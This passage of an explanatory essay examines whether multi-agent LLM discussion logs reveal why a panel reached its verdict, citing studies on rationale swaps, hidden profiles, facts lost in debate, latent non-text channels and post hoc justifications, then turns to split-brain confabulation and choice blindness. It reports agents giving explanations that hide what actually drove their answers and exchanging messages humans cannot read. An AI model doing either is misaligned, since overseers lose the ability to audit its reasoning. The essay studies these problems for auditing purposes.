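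The prompts may have contributed too. The agents were told at the start to reason step by step, but the last instruction before their second answer was only to give an answer. In a smaller sample, 5% of the agents that agreed after debate gave no reasoning steps. Some of the change may therefore come from agents writing less.

Medical experts had listed the main steps needed to answer each question. The agents' reasoning covered 87% of these steps before the debate and 80% afterwards, so a reader who saw only the final round would miss some relevant medical points that the agents had made earlier.

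### Making agents state their grounds

Wang and Yang tried to fix this with the Grounded Debate Protocol. For each step, an agent has to make one specific claim and name a medical fact, mechanism or guideline that supports it. When it replies to its peers, it must also say whether it agrees with, disagrees with or extends a particular claim, and explain why. It may change its answer only if it finds a factual error in its own reasoning or a peer gives stronger grounds.

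In one example, a patient has high blood sugar on two occasions. In the ordinary debate, both agents recommend metformin. Agent A says it agrees with Agent B's reasoning, and Agent B cites Agent A's analysis, but neither gives a diagnostic threshold or a treatment guideline. Under the protocol, they cite the blood sugar level that defines diabetes and the guideline that recommends metformin as the first drug to try.

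With the protocol, similarity rose during the debate from 0.836 to 0.914, while contradictions fell slightly, from 0.137 to 0.127. Some of the rise in similarity is expected, because an agent that has to comment on a peer's claim will usually repeat its words. Removing the protocol's labels from the text made little difference, but the repeated content remained. After the debate, the agents covered 86% of the experts' steps, more than in the ordinary debate but slightly less than before they talked.

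The protocol didn't make the answers more accurate. Agents answered 39.1% of these questions correctly under the protocol and 41.5% in the ordinary debate, a difference that could be due to chance. The protocol did make some disagreements easier to find. Among the 50 correct cases with the lowest alignment in each system, agents relied on contradictory facts in 15 under the protocol and in one after an ordinary debate. This helps auditors because a specific claim is easier to check than a vague expression of support. But an agent can cite a good guideline even if it chose its answer for another reason.

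### How much shared reasoning should we expect?

Agents that never talk to one another also give different reasons for the same answer. Bolla and colleagues compared all 15 pairs of six models on medical exam questions. On average, two models gave the same answer 81% of the time, but the overlap between the clinical concepts they cited was only 0.088. This overlap is the number of concepts both models cited divided by the number of different concepts either cited. If two models each cite five concepts and share one, the overlap is 1/9, or 0.11.

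The low overlap between models doesn't show that they agreed for different reasons, because a single model's lists of concepts overlap about as little with one another. When Bolla and colleagues asked each model the same question ten times, its lists overlapped by only 0.03 to 0.14, depending on the model. Some of this variation may be in wording, since one list might say "cleft palate" and another "facial malformation". The rest would mean that a model cites different reasons each time it is asked.

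In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) argue that a model that has learned the correct answer should keep explaining it by the same mechanism, while a model with a misconception has to generate a new justification each time. They sampled eight answers to each medical question from a small Qwen model. On one exam set, all eight answers agreed for 59% of the questions, and 13.4% of those unanimous answers were wrong.

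The researchers then scored how far the eight explanations supported one another. When they compared a right unanimous answer with a wrong one, the right one scored better 59% of the time on this exam and 61% on another, where chance would give 50%. Mutual support between explanations is therefore only weak evidence that an answer is right. Giving the model retrieved evidence against its answer was a little more informative. This overturned 14% to 27% of wrong unanimous answers, depending on the exam, and 3% to 6% of right ones.

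In *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) take the opposite view, arguing that a conclusion is more robust when agents reach it by different routes, because it doesn't depend on any single argument. They had five agents decide whether to remove each of 600 online posts, some of them hateful. One agent focused on harm, for example, and another on free expression. Human raters disagreed least about the posts on which the agents agreed for different reasons. Their average disagreement on those posts was 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.64 when the agents agreed for similar reasons.

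That comparison is fragile because the second group had only 24 posts. The agents were also told to give different reasons, so the posts on which they still agreed may have been the obvious ones. All five agents were versions of one model, and such agents tend to make the same mistakes even before they talk.

Still, Wawer and Chudziak are right that different reasons need not be a fault. That depends on whether the reasons can all be true. Unstable income and a missed payment can both count against the decorator's loan, and together they make a stronger case for refusal than either alone. The three accounts of atropine can't all be true, so at least two agents reached the right treatment with a false belief about the drug. That could matter if the next patient needs a drug that works differently.

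### Which reason is the group's?

Even good reasons for a refusal aren't necessarily the panel's reasons, because a majority can vote to refuse without a majority accepting any one reason. At the loan panel's first ballot, A and B voted to refuse for different reasons. If only A thought the income too unstable and only B thought the missed payment disqualifying, a separate vote on each reason would have rejected both by 2 to 1, even though refusal won by 2 to 1.

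In that case, A refused because of income, B refused because of the missed payment, and two refusals were enough to deny the loan under the lender's rule, so neither rationale is the group's reason. Wawer and Chudziak similarly recommend keeping the explanations separate when agents agree for different reasons. This would also be more useful to the decorator than a summary that mentioned only the missed payment, because she could see that steadying her income might win over A and get her the loan by 2 to 1.

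A single rationale can be called the group's reason if enough agents decided because of it to produce the verdict under the decision rule. If the panel decides by majority, and A and C both refuse the loan because of unstable income, income is the majority's reason, even if B refuses because of the missed payment. If the lender requires unanimity, B's reason is also part of the explanation. If a supervisor agent decides, the group's reason is whatever the supervisor based its decision on, which may be an argument or just the number of agents on each side.

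By the end of the discussion, all three agents cite unstable income. They may have come to share a reason, or only to use the same words. Qian's experiments showed that instructions about tone can easily change the agreement agents express without changing their choices. The lender can tell the decorator that all three agents cited her unstable income and that this is a reasonable ground for refusing a loan, but it can't tell her that this is why the panel refused unless it has tested what led the agents to their decision.

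## Does the verdict depend on what the discussion recorded?

Some panels leave the verdict to a separate agent that reads what the others wrote. Suppose the lender adds such an agent, D, and gives it the decorator's file and the loan panel's transcript. Even if A, B and C all acted on the reasons they wrote down, D might decide from the file alone. The lender would then have an accurate record of a discussion that had no effect on the verdict. An investigator can test for this by changing only the transcript D reads and seeing whether the verdict changes.

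### Changing only the rationale

Zhang and Wu (2026), in *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, ran this kind of test on a small chain of agents. A reasoner agent proposes an answer to a question and writes a rationale for it. A verifier agent reads the source passages, the proposed answer and the rationale, then gives a final answer and judges whether the output is supported. Zhang and Wu used 400 questions that require combining several facts, with a DeepSeek model in both roles.

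For each question, the experiment kept the passages and the proposed answer fixed and varied only the rationale. The verifier received the original rationale, no rationale, a harmless paraphrase, a version with a key name, date or place replaced by a wrong one, or a version that implied a different answer. The table compares each change with the original rationale and gives the range across three sets of questions.

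| Change to the rationale | "Supported" judgement changed | Final answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 3–14% | 1–3% |
| Paraphrased | 1–4% | 0–1% |
| Key detail swapped | 34–55% | 2–15% |
| Made to imply another answer | 35–51% | 9–30% |

Of the "supported" judgements, 1.5% changed even when the researchers reran the original version unchanged, so the paraphrases had almost no effect. The original rationales also barely affected accuracy, which changed by no more than one percentage point when the researchers removed them.

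The corrupted rationales had a much larger effect on the "supported" judgement than on the answer, partly because the verifier was instructed to check the rationale. In one case, the corrupted text described Fiorello La Guardia as mayor of Chicago instead of New York. The verifier kept the correct answer but marked it unsupported, which is a reasonable response to a false explanation. When the verifier was prompted to judge only whether the answer was supported, corrupted rationales still changed 10% to 22% of the judgements, compared with at most 2.5% for paraphrases.

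The verifier's answers may have been stable because it could copy the proposed answer. Zhang and Wu tested this by leaving out the proposed answer on 100 of the questions. Corrupted rationales then changed 13% to 22% of final answers, compared with 2% to 9% on the same questions when the proposed answer was included. Removing the rationale changed 14% of answers, compared with 1% before. The "supported" judgement still changed more often than the answer, in 50% to 60% of cases.

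Zhang and Wu call a rationale an active channel if changing its content changes what the receiving agent does, and an inert channel if the receiver largely ignores it. The same rationale can be either, depending on the model that reads it. On one set of questions, corrupted rationales changed 75% to 77% of the judgements when a Qwen model was the verifier and 28% when a Claude model was. With DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, they changed only 2% to 8%. DeepSeek-R1 may have worked out the support from the passages without relying on the rationale, or it may have noticed the planted errors and corrected for them.

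The verdict isn't necessarily worse when the discussion has no effect on it. D might judge loans better if it relied on the file instead. But the lender would then have to look for the cause of the refusal in how D used the file, and sending the decorator the panel's transcript wouldn't explain the refusal.

Loan decisions may also depend on a transcript more than factual answers do. When the task was to judge whether evidence supported a scientific claim, corrupted rationales changed 34% to 45% of the final answers. D's task is similar because it has to judge whether a file supports a loan, and the file contains no phrase that D could copy as the answer.

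### Following a wrong conclusion

Zhang and Wu's verifier usually kept a good answer when it read a bad rationale. Receiving agents are less reliable when the message also contains a wrong answer. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a receiving agent enough evidence to answer for itself, then hid another agent's message, showed it, or showed it with its conclusion reversed. They tested five receiving models on five sets of tasks, such as writing database queries and answering questions about several documents.

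The receivers could solve 2,667 cases without the message. Showing them the message turned 297 of those answers (11.1%) from right to wrong, and the rate was 32% in the worst combination of model and task. In 77 of the 82 changes the researchers checked, the receiver had adopted the sender's wrong answer. On the database task, one model made 17 such changes after seeing the message and only 2 when it had the same number of attempts without it, so asking again was not the main cause.

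Messages also corrected many wrong answers. When the receivers had their own evidence, the benefits and harms nearly cancelled out, and accuracy fell by 0.6 points on average. As in Hao and colleagues' debates, many individual answers depended on what another agent had written, even though the average change was close to zero.

The conclusion alone could change an answer. Gong and colleagues edited the final-answer line and one sentence stating the conclusion, leaving the rest of the reasoning as it was. The edits had a statistically significant effect in four of nine tests. Presenting the message as "unverified tool output" instead of a teammate's work made no detectable difference, although labels had mattered in the debates described earlier.

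The receivers' own explanations were misleading about this. Two annotators read 60 explanations from cases in which a receiver had abandoned a right answer. They agreed almost perfectly that the receiver had cited the relevant evidence and then followed the peer's wrong answer anyway. If D did the same, its explanation would be full of details from the decorator's file, and a reader would assume that D had based its decision on the file.

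### When each agent holds a different fact

The case for relying on transcripts is strongest when the deciding agent needs information that only the others have. Suppose the lender splits the decorator's file among three agents. A sees only her earnings, B sees only her payment history, and C, which makes the decision, sees only the loan terms. If C's decision depends on how much her earnings vary, that information must have come from A through the messages, so they must contain whatever C learned about her income.

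Psychologists have long studied groups in this position with hidden-profile tasks. All members share some facts that favour a wrong option, and each also has a private fact that helps reveal the right one. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, gave such tasks to AI agents. In one, four agents choose where to evacuate people. The shared facts make a town beyond a bridge and another beyond a tunnel look better than a nearby hill. One agent has the private information that the river's water level is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. The other two hold facts about a supply truck heading for the tunnel and a fire that blocks it. The agents can see that they should choose the hill only if they pool these facts.

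On three tasks of this kind, agents running on GPT-4.1 chose correctly 0.8% of the time before discussion and 23.3% afterwards. Agents that had all the facts from the start were right 73.3% of the time. Human groups improved from 12.5% to 38.5%, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. Across 65 tasks and 15 models, groups with the facts split among their members averaged 30.1% accuracy after discussion, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%.

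Li and colleagues found that agents could use private facts once somebody had mentioned them, but often settled on what everyone already knew. Human groups have a similar weakness. A meta-analysis cited in *Consilience* (2026) found that they discuss shared information substantially more than unique information. A transcript of such a discussion could accurately explain why the group chose the bridge, but it would lack the fact that should have changed the group's mind, because nobody mentioned it.

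The rise from 0.8% to 23.3% also doesn't prove that the agents used one another's facts. In the evacuation task, a confused agent that picked one of the three places at random would be right a third of the time. A paired design provides better evidence. The researcher writes two versions of each problem, giving the receiver the same material in both but changing one of the sender's facts so that the right answer changes too. If the receiver's answer changes to match more often than it would by chance, the changed fact must have influenced it through the message.

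*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, 2026) used this design with two agents that each held part of a chain of facts. The receiver answered 8.6% of problems correctly with no message, 72.9% with the proper message and 9.3% with a message written for a different problem. When the researchers replaced the sender's fact, the receiver changed its answer 89.4% of the time and gave the answer that matched the new fact 72.9% of the time.

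The lender could do the same by changing only A's copy of the earnings, so that they are a steady £2,600 a month instead of varying between £900 and £4,200. If C then approved the loan more often, the earnings must have affected the verdict through A's messages. To test whether C was only following A's recommendation, the lender would need another comparison in which A reports the figures but gives no recommendation.

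It should also check that C needs the message, because splitting the evidence between agents doesn't guarantee that the answer depends on what they tell each other. Gazzaev and colleagues gave two agents ordinary science questions with eight options, and each agent had one of the two supporting facts. The receiver got 72.6% right with no message and 80.8% after several exchanges.

### Facts that disappear along the way

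Even when agents mention a fact, they may drop it later in the discussion. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) built DelibTrace, a framework for following individual facts through a debate. They broke the background to each question into short factual statements and marked a statement as critical if leaving it out could change how someone would judge the question. Each agent received some of the facts and an initial position, yes or no. The questions came from 710 everyday moral disputes and 1,044 news stories.

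Nearly all the critical facts appeared in the agents' messages before the debate. By the third round, between 22% and more than 72% of them had disappeared from every agent's message, depending on the model, the type of question and which agents could read each other's messages. GPT-4.1 lost the most. When its agents debated news stories and all read each other's messages, they lost 67.8% of the critical facts. When they wrote for three rounds without reading each other's messages, they lost only 19.2%, so most of the loss came from the interaction.

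Some loss is normal, since a good summary leaves things out. Human annotators agreed with the labels for critical facts 77% of the time, so some of the missing facts may not have been very important. But GPT-5 judged that the facts remaining in the last round would give a misleading picture of the issue in 64.5% of the moral disputes, up from 31.0% after the first round, and in 58.4% of the news stories, up from 33.9%.

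Wan and colleagues also tested debating agents on clear-cut moral disputes that a single model had judged correctly from the full background. The agents got 19.2% of them wrong, which the researchers attribute to the lost facts. The assigned positions and chance variation may also have contributed, especially since the researchers had selected cases that the single model got right.

The facts disappeared from the agents' latest messages, but a complete log would still contain them in the earlier rounds. Suppose A mentions in the first round that the decorator's missed payment was two years ago, and nobody mentions the date again. Someone reading the whole transcript might assume that the panel took the date into account, although it may have had no influence by the time the agents voted. An agent can also keep using a fact that it has stopped repeating, so the date's absence from the last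 round doesn't show that the agents ignored it.

### Can a closed discussion learn about the evidence?

Shin (2026), in *The Reasoning Trap*, argues that agents who only read one another must lose touch with the evidence. The argument uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let E be the evidence and Oᵗ the agents' messages in round t. If they write each round using only the messages from the round before, information can flow only along the chain

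E → O⁰ → O¹ → O² → …

A theorem called the data processing inequality then says that

I(E; Oᵗ⁺¹) ≤ I(E; Oᵗ)

where I stands for mutual information. The messages in each round can tell a reader no more about the evidence than the messages in the round before.

Suppose an applicant is equally likely to have missed a payment or not, and A reports this correctly 90% of the time. A's message carries about 0.53 bits of information about the payment. B sees only A's message and passes it on correctly 90% of the time. B's message is right 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) and carries only 0.32 bits. B can't recover what A got wrong, however carefully it thinks about A's message.

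Shin's theorem requires that the agents receive the evidence only once, at the start. On the loan panel, every agent has the decorator's file in its prompt each time it writes, so B can look at the file, see that A is mistaken and say so. Information can flow directly from E to every round, and the inequality doesn't apply. Shin accepts this, and also proves that information about the evidence can't fall if each round keeps the earlier text and adds something written with direct access to the evidence. Many ordinary debates fall outside the theorem because the software repeats the question, with all the evidence in it, in every round.

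The inequality applies only to the newest messages, but a complete transcript also keeps the oldest ones. If D reads the whole transcript, it has at least as much information about the evidence as the first messages contained. It might have less if the software gives it only the last round or a summary.

A closed discussion could also improve a verdict without adding to what the agents know about the evidence, by working out what the evidence implies. In the earlier question about televisions, the product of 0.3 and 0.24 contains no information beyond the two numbers, but an agent that calculates it can answer the question.

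Conversely, the evidence for agents' statements can weaken much more than the accuracy of their verdicts. On 300 scientific claims, one form of debate was 88% as accurate as answering without debate, while Shin's measure of how well the evidence supported the agents' statements fell by 43%. A reader who checked only the verdicts would miss most of that decline.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) uses the same inequality to compare a group with a single agent that sees everything. The single agent could write the group's messages itself and then decide as the group would, so in principle it can do at least as well. In the paper's experiments, single agents matched or beat groups given the same amount of reasoning text, except when that amount was too small for useful reasoning.

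The comparison assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of what it reads. Tran and Kiela acknowledge that groups may do better when a long or noisy text overwhelms one agent. *PACE* (2026) adds other exceptions, including tasks that require different agents to hold different material. C is in that position when the lender splits the file. A's message adds nothing to the three agents' combined knowledge, but C can learn something from it that C had no other way to learn.

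### What the log can leave out

The loan panel's agents can influence one another only through text, but agents in other designs can do so in ways that don't appear in the text.

In *Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels*, Lorup (2026) studied a 7-billion-parameter model that plays two roles in one continuous text. A proposer reasons in private and then speaks in public, and a verifier, which can't read the private part, replies. Lorup replaced the proposer's private reasoning with an equally long passage from another example, kept every public word the same, and tested whether the swap made the verifier's original reply less likely.

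In 23.6% to 39.3% of cases, depending on the model version, each piece of the reply became at least about 5% less likely on average. In the opposite direction, from the verifier's private reasoning to the proposer's next turn, this happened in only 2.3% to 7.0% of cases.

The influence reached the verifier through the model's activations. As the model processes each public word, its activations reflect everything the proposer has written so far, including the private reasoning. The verifier uses those activations as well as the word itself. When Lorup blocked the connections from the private text to the public words, the effect disappeared. The experiment measured the probability of a fixed reply, so it doesn't show how often the verifier would have reached a different conclusion. This route also requires the roles to share activations, so it doesn't exist in the loan panel, where each agent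 processes the others' words afresh.

Some designers have agents exchange messages without words. In Gazzaev and colleagues' experiments, the sender compressed its internal state into four lists of numbers, which the receiver read. The receiver's answer depended heavily on these messages, but a human reader could not understand a log of them.

Researchers can still test such a channel by swapping its contents. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) compares the sender's message for the current question with three alternatives: a message the same sender produced for another question, a message the receiver produced for itself, and no message. It also distinguishes the information in a message from the receiver's use of it, because a message can contain the sender's answer without affecting the receiver.

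Readers also can't always tell from a plain-text log how easily the discussion could have gone another way. A model may score two possible next words almost equally, but the transcript contains only the one it chose. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) looked for these near-ties in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*. Five agents discussed three health insurance policies for 20 rounds, always choosing the highest-scoring word, so rerunning the discussion reproduced it exactly. The researchers then made one small change to the model's activations at a chosen point.

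When the leading candidates were nearly tied, 604 of 5,120 nudges (11.8%) changed the text within the next ten tokens. When one candidate was well ahead, none of 2,560 did. With the strongest nudges excluded, the rates were 6% and zero. The researchers let 15 of the altered discussions run to the end. The wording remained different in all of them, and three ended with a different policy.

In those three discussions, altered text from one agent led the others to a different policy, so a verdict can depend on what the discussion recorded even when the record doesn't fully explain it. A reader of the original log could follow every argument for the chosen policy without learning that slightly different wording would have led to another. An exact replay wouldn't reveal this either, because it repeats the same wording every time. The 15 cases don't show how often a change in wording changes the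 verdict in practice, since Shimao and Khern-am-nuai chose where to nudge and continued only discussions that had already changed.

Finally, the software may add some of the reasons to the log after the decision. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) describes this in an appendix. Each agent wrote an action and a reason, but the software chose the agent's actual action separately, by sampling from the model's probabilities. It discarded any reason that contradicted the sampled action and, if other agents were going to see a reason, asked the model for a new one to fit the action.

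Where agents could see one another's reasons, the original reason contradicted the action in 27.2% of 92,874 decisions. The software supplied a new reason in 11.0% of all decisions and left the reason blank in 16.2%. Magistrali and Shani call the new reasons "post hoc justifications". These reasons fitted the actions, so a reader could identify them only from the software's record of which reasons it had replaced.

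## What do split-brain patients show about explaining one's own actions?

Unlike Magistrali and Shani's software, which kept a record of the reasons it had replaced, people keep no record of the reasons for their decisions, so there is usually nothing to check their explanations against. In the 1970s, psychologists could check the explanations of a few patients who had undergone an unusual brain operation. The psychologists caused an action themselves, in a way the patient couldn't report, and then asked the patient why it had happened.

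### Sending a picture to half a brain

Split-brain patients had severe epilepsy that other treatments had failed to control. During a seizure, abnormal electrical activity can spread from one half of the brain, or hemisphere, to the other. To limit this spread, surgeons cut the corpus callosum, a thick bundle of nerve fibres that is the largest connection between the hemispheres. Michael Gazzaniga, who has tested such patients since the 1960s, reports in Scientific American's *Spheres of Influence* that seizures fell by 60% to 70% in most patients, and that most of them noticed no change in how they thought.

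The operation does change what visual information each hemisphere receives. Each hemisphere receives information from both eyes, but only about what lies on the opposite side of the point a person is looking at. The corpus callosum normally passes this information across, but after the operation it can stay in one hemisphere as long as the patient doesn't look towards the picture being shown. Researchers therefore ask the patient to stare at a dot, then flash the picture to one side of it for a fraction of a second.

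In most people the left hemisphere controls speech, and each hemisphere controls the fingers of the opposite hand. A split-brain patient can therefore name an object flashed on the right. When the object appears on the left, the patient typically reports seeing nothing, but can still pick it out with the left hand.

*A Divided Mind* (LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga, 1977) described P.S., the most famous of these patients, soon after his operation. He first had severe convulsions in early childhood, and surgeons cut his corpus callosum in January 1976. Unusually, he could read with both hemispheres, but he could speak only with the left. In one test, the researchers said "Who blank?" aloud and flashed the missing words, "are you?", to his right hemisphere. He spelled his name, "Paul", in Scrabble letters, mostly with his left hand. When they asked him what the flashed words were, he couldn't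 say.

### The claw and the shovel

Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed P.S. two pictures at once. A chicken's claw on the right reached only his left hemisphere, and a snow scene on the left reached only his right hemisphere. Four smaller pictures lay in front of each hand, and he had to point with each hand to the one that went with what he had seen. His right hand pointed to a chicken, which goes with the claw, and his left hand pointed to a shovel, which goes with the snow.

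The researchers then asked him why he had chosen them. P.S. could see both of his hands, but the hemisphere that controlled his speech had received only the picture of the claw. According to Gazzaniga, he replied that the claw went with the chicken, "and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed".

The first half of that answer is probably true. The second half is false, but the patient gave it just as easily, and a listener who didn't know about the snow would have had no reason to doubt it.

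P.S. also made up reasons for following commands. When "stand up" was flashed to his right hemisphere, he stood, and when the experimenter asked why, he said, "Oh, I needed to stretch" (LeDoux, Michel and Lau, 2020, *A little history goes a long way*). Gazzaniga describes a woman who laughed when the command to laugh reached her right hemisphere, then told the researchers they were funny. When they showed her right hemisphere something unpleasant, she denied seeing anything but said she felt upset, and blamed the experimenter. The feeling had evidently reached her speaking hemisphere, but information about its cause had not.

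### A cause the experimenter planted

Nobody can contradict a person who stands up in a meeting and says they needed to stretch, but the experimenters could contradict P.S. because they had chosen the command. A single correct choice from four pictures might be luck, but a seated man is unlikely to stand up by chance just after reading an instruction to do so. If the experimenters had flashed a different command, he would presumably have done something else, even if he did need to stretch.

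His legs may well have been stiff, and people do clean out chicken sheds with shovels. These reasons could justify what he did, even though they didn't cause it.

It is harder to show that the patients believed what they said. A patient asked "Why did you do that?" might offer a guess just to oblige. LeDoux, Michel and Lau call the remark about stretching "pure confabulation", but the main evidence that it was sincere is how readily P.S. made it. Asking patients how sure they are would be a better test. *Visual integration across fixation* (2023) reports such a test with another split-brain patient, DDC, who had to say whether two shapes matched. He couldn't compare shapes on opposite sides of the dot, yet he was confident in his answers. DDC wasn't asked to give reasons, but his confidence makes it easier to believe that P.S. didn't notice what he was missing.

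### The interpreter

In *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998), Gazzaniga calls this "creative, narrative talent" the interpreter. He proposes that a system in the left hemisphere constantly looks for reasons for events, including the person's own actions and moods, and accepts the first plausible explanation even when it lacks the relevant facts. He thinks this habit is useful because someone who asks why something happened can cope better when it happens again. He also suggests that it makes people feel like a single self, although many separate brain processes produce their behaviour.

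Gazzaniga believes that the interpreter works the same way in people with intact brains. He cites a 1962 experiment in which Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer injected volunteers with adrenaline, which makes the heart race and the hands tremble. Each volunteer then met an actor who behaved either joyfully or angrily. Volunteers who knew what the drug did attributed their symptoms to it, while those who didn't know reported feeling elated or angry, like the actor. But since the informed volunteers gave the true cause, the experiment suggests only that people give wrong explanations when they don't know the cause, which is a weaker claim than that they invent reasons even when they know it.

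Gazzaniga's evidence that the system sits in the left hemisphere comes partly from a guessing game. A light appears at the top of a screen 80% of the time and at the bottom 20% of the time, in random order. Anyone who always guesses "top" will be right 80% of the time. People usually look for a pattern instead and guess "top" on about 80% of turns, which makes them right only

(0.8 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 68%

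of the time. Gazzaniga reports that the right hemisphere always guesses "top", while the left looks for a pattern and can always supply a theory when asked.

When later tests of the game used faces, which the right hemisphere recognises better, the right hemisphere matched its guesses to the frequencies and the left responded at random. Gazzaniga argues that each hemisphere leaves a task to the other if the other specialises in it. The results still count against the idea that only the left hemisphere behaves as if there were a pattern to find.

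Another problem with the main experiments is that researchers asked the hemisphere that could talk "why?", so it isn't surprising that this hemisphere supplied the explanations. A fairer comparison was possible with P.S., who could spell out answers with his left hand. Researchers could have asked his right hemisphere to explain something his right hand had done, to see whether it invented reasons too.

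LeDoux, Michel and Lau describe a second idea that the researchers drew on at the time, Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance. It holds that people feel stress when what happens doesn't match what they expect, and that they try to reduce that stress. P.S. found himself standing without having decided to, and a reason made this less disturbing. The theory explains why he might want a reason, and the interpreter is meant to explain how he came up with one, so both could be right. If dissonance is the main motive, though, people should invent fewer reasons for actions that don't surprise them.

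### Very few patients

*Spheres of Influence* says that researchers have tested only ten split-brain patients thoroughly, and these ten may not be typical of other people. In a Caltech thesis, Myers (1984) argued that the patients there were probably representative of people with normal brains, because they had little other brain damage and had surgery well after their hemispheres had specialised. But Myers acknowledged concerns about the small sample, the differences between patients and the effects of long-term epilepsy.

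These concerns apply strongly to P.S. His early seizures began on the left side of his brain, which may be why his right hemisphere acquired so much language. In 1977, it had more than researchers had seen in any other split-brain patient, and LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga warned that he showed "what *can* exist, rather than what necessarily exists normally". Gazzaniga later conceded that his first three patients had been unusual too, since most people's right hemispheres can't handle even rudimentary language. A patient with a typical right hemisphere couldn't use it to read "stand up", and so would have had no action to explain. The test with the claw and the snow needs much less language because it uses pictures.

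The published accounts also include memorable remarks without showing how common such remarks were. LeDoux, Michel and Lau write that P.S. "routinely" told a story that made sense of his actions, but they don't say on how many trials he did so, or how often he admitted that he didn't know. Another patient, Joe, drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" had reached his right hemisphere. De Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) say in *Split-Brain* that his comments showed no insight into why he had drawn it, which could mean that he gave a false reason or none at all.

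Details can also change when researchers retell a case. In the 1977 report, P.S.'s right hemisphere spelled "automobile race" as the job he would choose. In the 2020 account, which shares an author with that report, it spelled "race car driver". The change is harmless, but it is a reason to be cautious about the exact wording of remarks known mainly from anecdotes.

All this makes it impossible to say how common such explanations are, even among split-brain patients. It is a much smaller problem for the claim that they occur, because a few clear cases can establish that.

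### One mind or two?

Most of the recent argument about split-brain patients concerns consciousness. Some researchers believe that the operation leaves two conscious minds in one head. In one test, a digit appeared on Joe's left, and he guessed it aloud while his left hand pointed up or down to show whether he should guess higher or lower. De Haan and colleagues point out that this looks like two minds talking, but that Joe may have known the digit and had trouble saying it.

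*Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness* (Pinto, Neville and colleagues, 2017) tested two patients and confirmed that they couldn't compare pictures on opposite sides of their visual field. Contrary to the textbook account, the patients could report that something had appeared on the left, and where, by speaking or with either hand. One patient matched pictures better when they appeared on the left and matched them to words better when they appeared on the right, regardless of which hand he used or whether he spoke. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the patients had divided perception but undivided consciousness.

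De Haan and colleagues describe three possible explanations for this unity, which could all be partly true. Information may cross through deeper parts of the brain that surgery leaves intact, or each hemisphere may have some control over the arm on its own side. Third, as Lukas Volz and Gazzaniga suggested in a reply to Pinto and colleagues, the hemispheres may cue each other. For example, a slight movement of the eyes or face could indicate where something had appeared. Both of Pinto and colleagues' patients had also had their operations decades earlier, as Discover magazine noted, and their brains may have developed new ways to share information.

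Gazzaniga had learned that a split-brain patient's two hemispheres can appear to combine information when they have not. He once flashed "bow" to one hemisphere and "arrow" to the other, and the patient drew a bow and arrow. When he flashed "sky" and "scraper", the patient drew a sky above a comb-like scraper rather than a skyscraper, which showed that each hemisphere had drawn its own word on the same sheet of paper.

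Pinto, Volz and their co-authors agreed in the 2020 review that the evidence couldn't settle whether a split-brain patient has one conscious mind or two. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) examined how much of the connection has to be lost. It compared three patients whose corpus callosum surgeons had cut completely with one, BT, who had about a centimetre left at the back. The three showed the usual failures, such as being unable to name an object held in the left hand. BT showed none, even on tests of touch, which the researchers had expected him to fail. He had also had nearly six years to recover before his first test, compared with less than three for the others, so the spared fibres may not fully explain the difference.

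### What the dispute leaves standing

These findings don't make P.S.'s explanations true. Cues between the hemispheres, or a few surviving fibres, would have helped him give the right reason, so they can hardly explain why he gave the wrong one. Surgeons operated on him before brain scans could confirm that such a cut was complete, but he couldn't name words flashed to his right hemisphere, which suggests that little information crossed to the left.

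Pinto and colleagues' results suggest that P.S. may have known more than he said. If he could tell that something had flashed on the left, a better answer would have been that he had seen something there but didn't know what, instead of the one he gave about the chicken shed.

The dispute matters more for whether he was explaining *his own* action. If he had one mind, he gave a false reason for something he had done himself. If he had two, the one that spoke was explaining what the other had done, without knowing the other's reasons, and mistook the action for its own. The reason is false either way, but the first case would tell us more about how people explain themselves.

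Neither case closely resembles ordinary life. In most people, the corpus callosum gives the speaking hemisphere much of the information that P.S. lacked. The patients show that someone can explain an action fluently, and apparently sincerely, without access to its cause, so a ready answer is poor evidence that the speaker knows the cause. To find out how often healthy people give such explanations, researchers would have to introduce known causes for ordinary choices, or secretly swap what people chose, as choice-blindness experiments do.

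## What do choice-blindness experiments show about people's reasons?

In ordinary life, people can overlook a cause of their choice as simple as where something lies on a table. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passersby which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned position. When they asked directly whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone said no.

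Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people usually explain a choice by working out what would plausibly lead anyone to make it, rather than by looking back at how they made it. They do this using theories of behaviour that they share with the people around them. For example, they would cite the sheerness of stockings rather than their position, which isn't a plausible reason for liking them. This account resembles Gazzaniga's interpreter, but it applies to people who haven't had brain surgery and doesn't depend on claims about the brain's hemispheres.

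If the theories are shared, an outsider should be able to guess what people will say. Nisbett and a colleague tested this by asking women to read a job applicant's file. The researchers varied five facts, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant and said how much each fact had influenced them. Observers who hadn't seen the file guessed how much each fact would matter.

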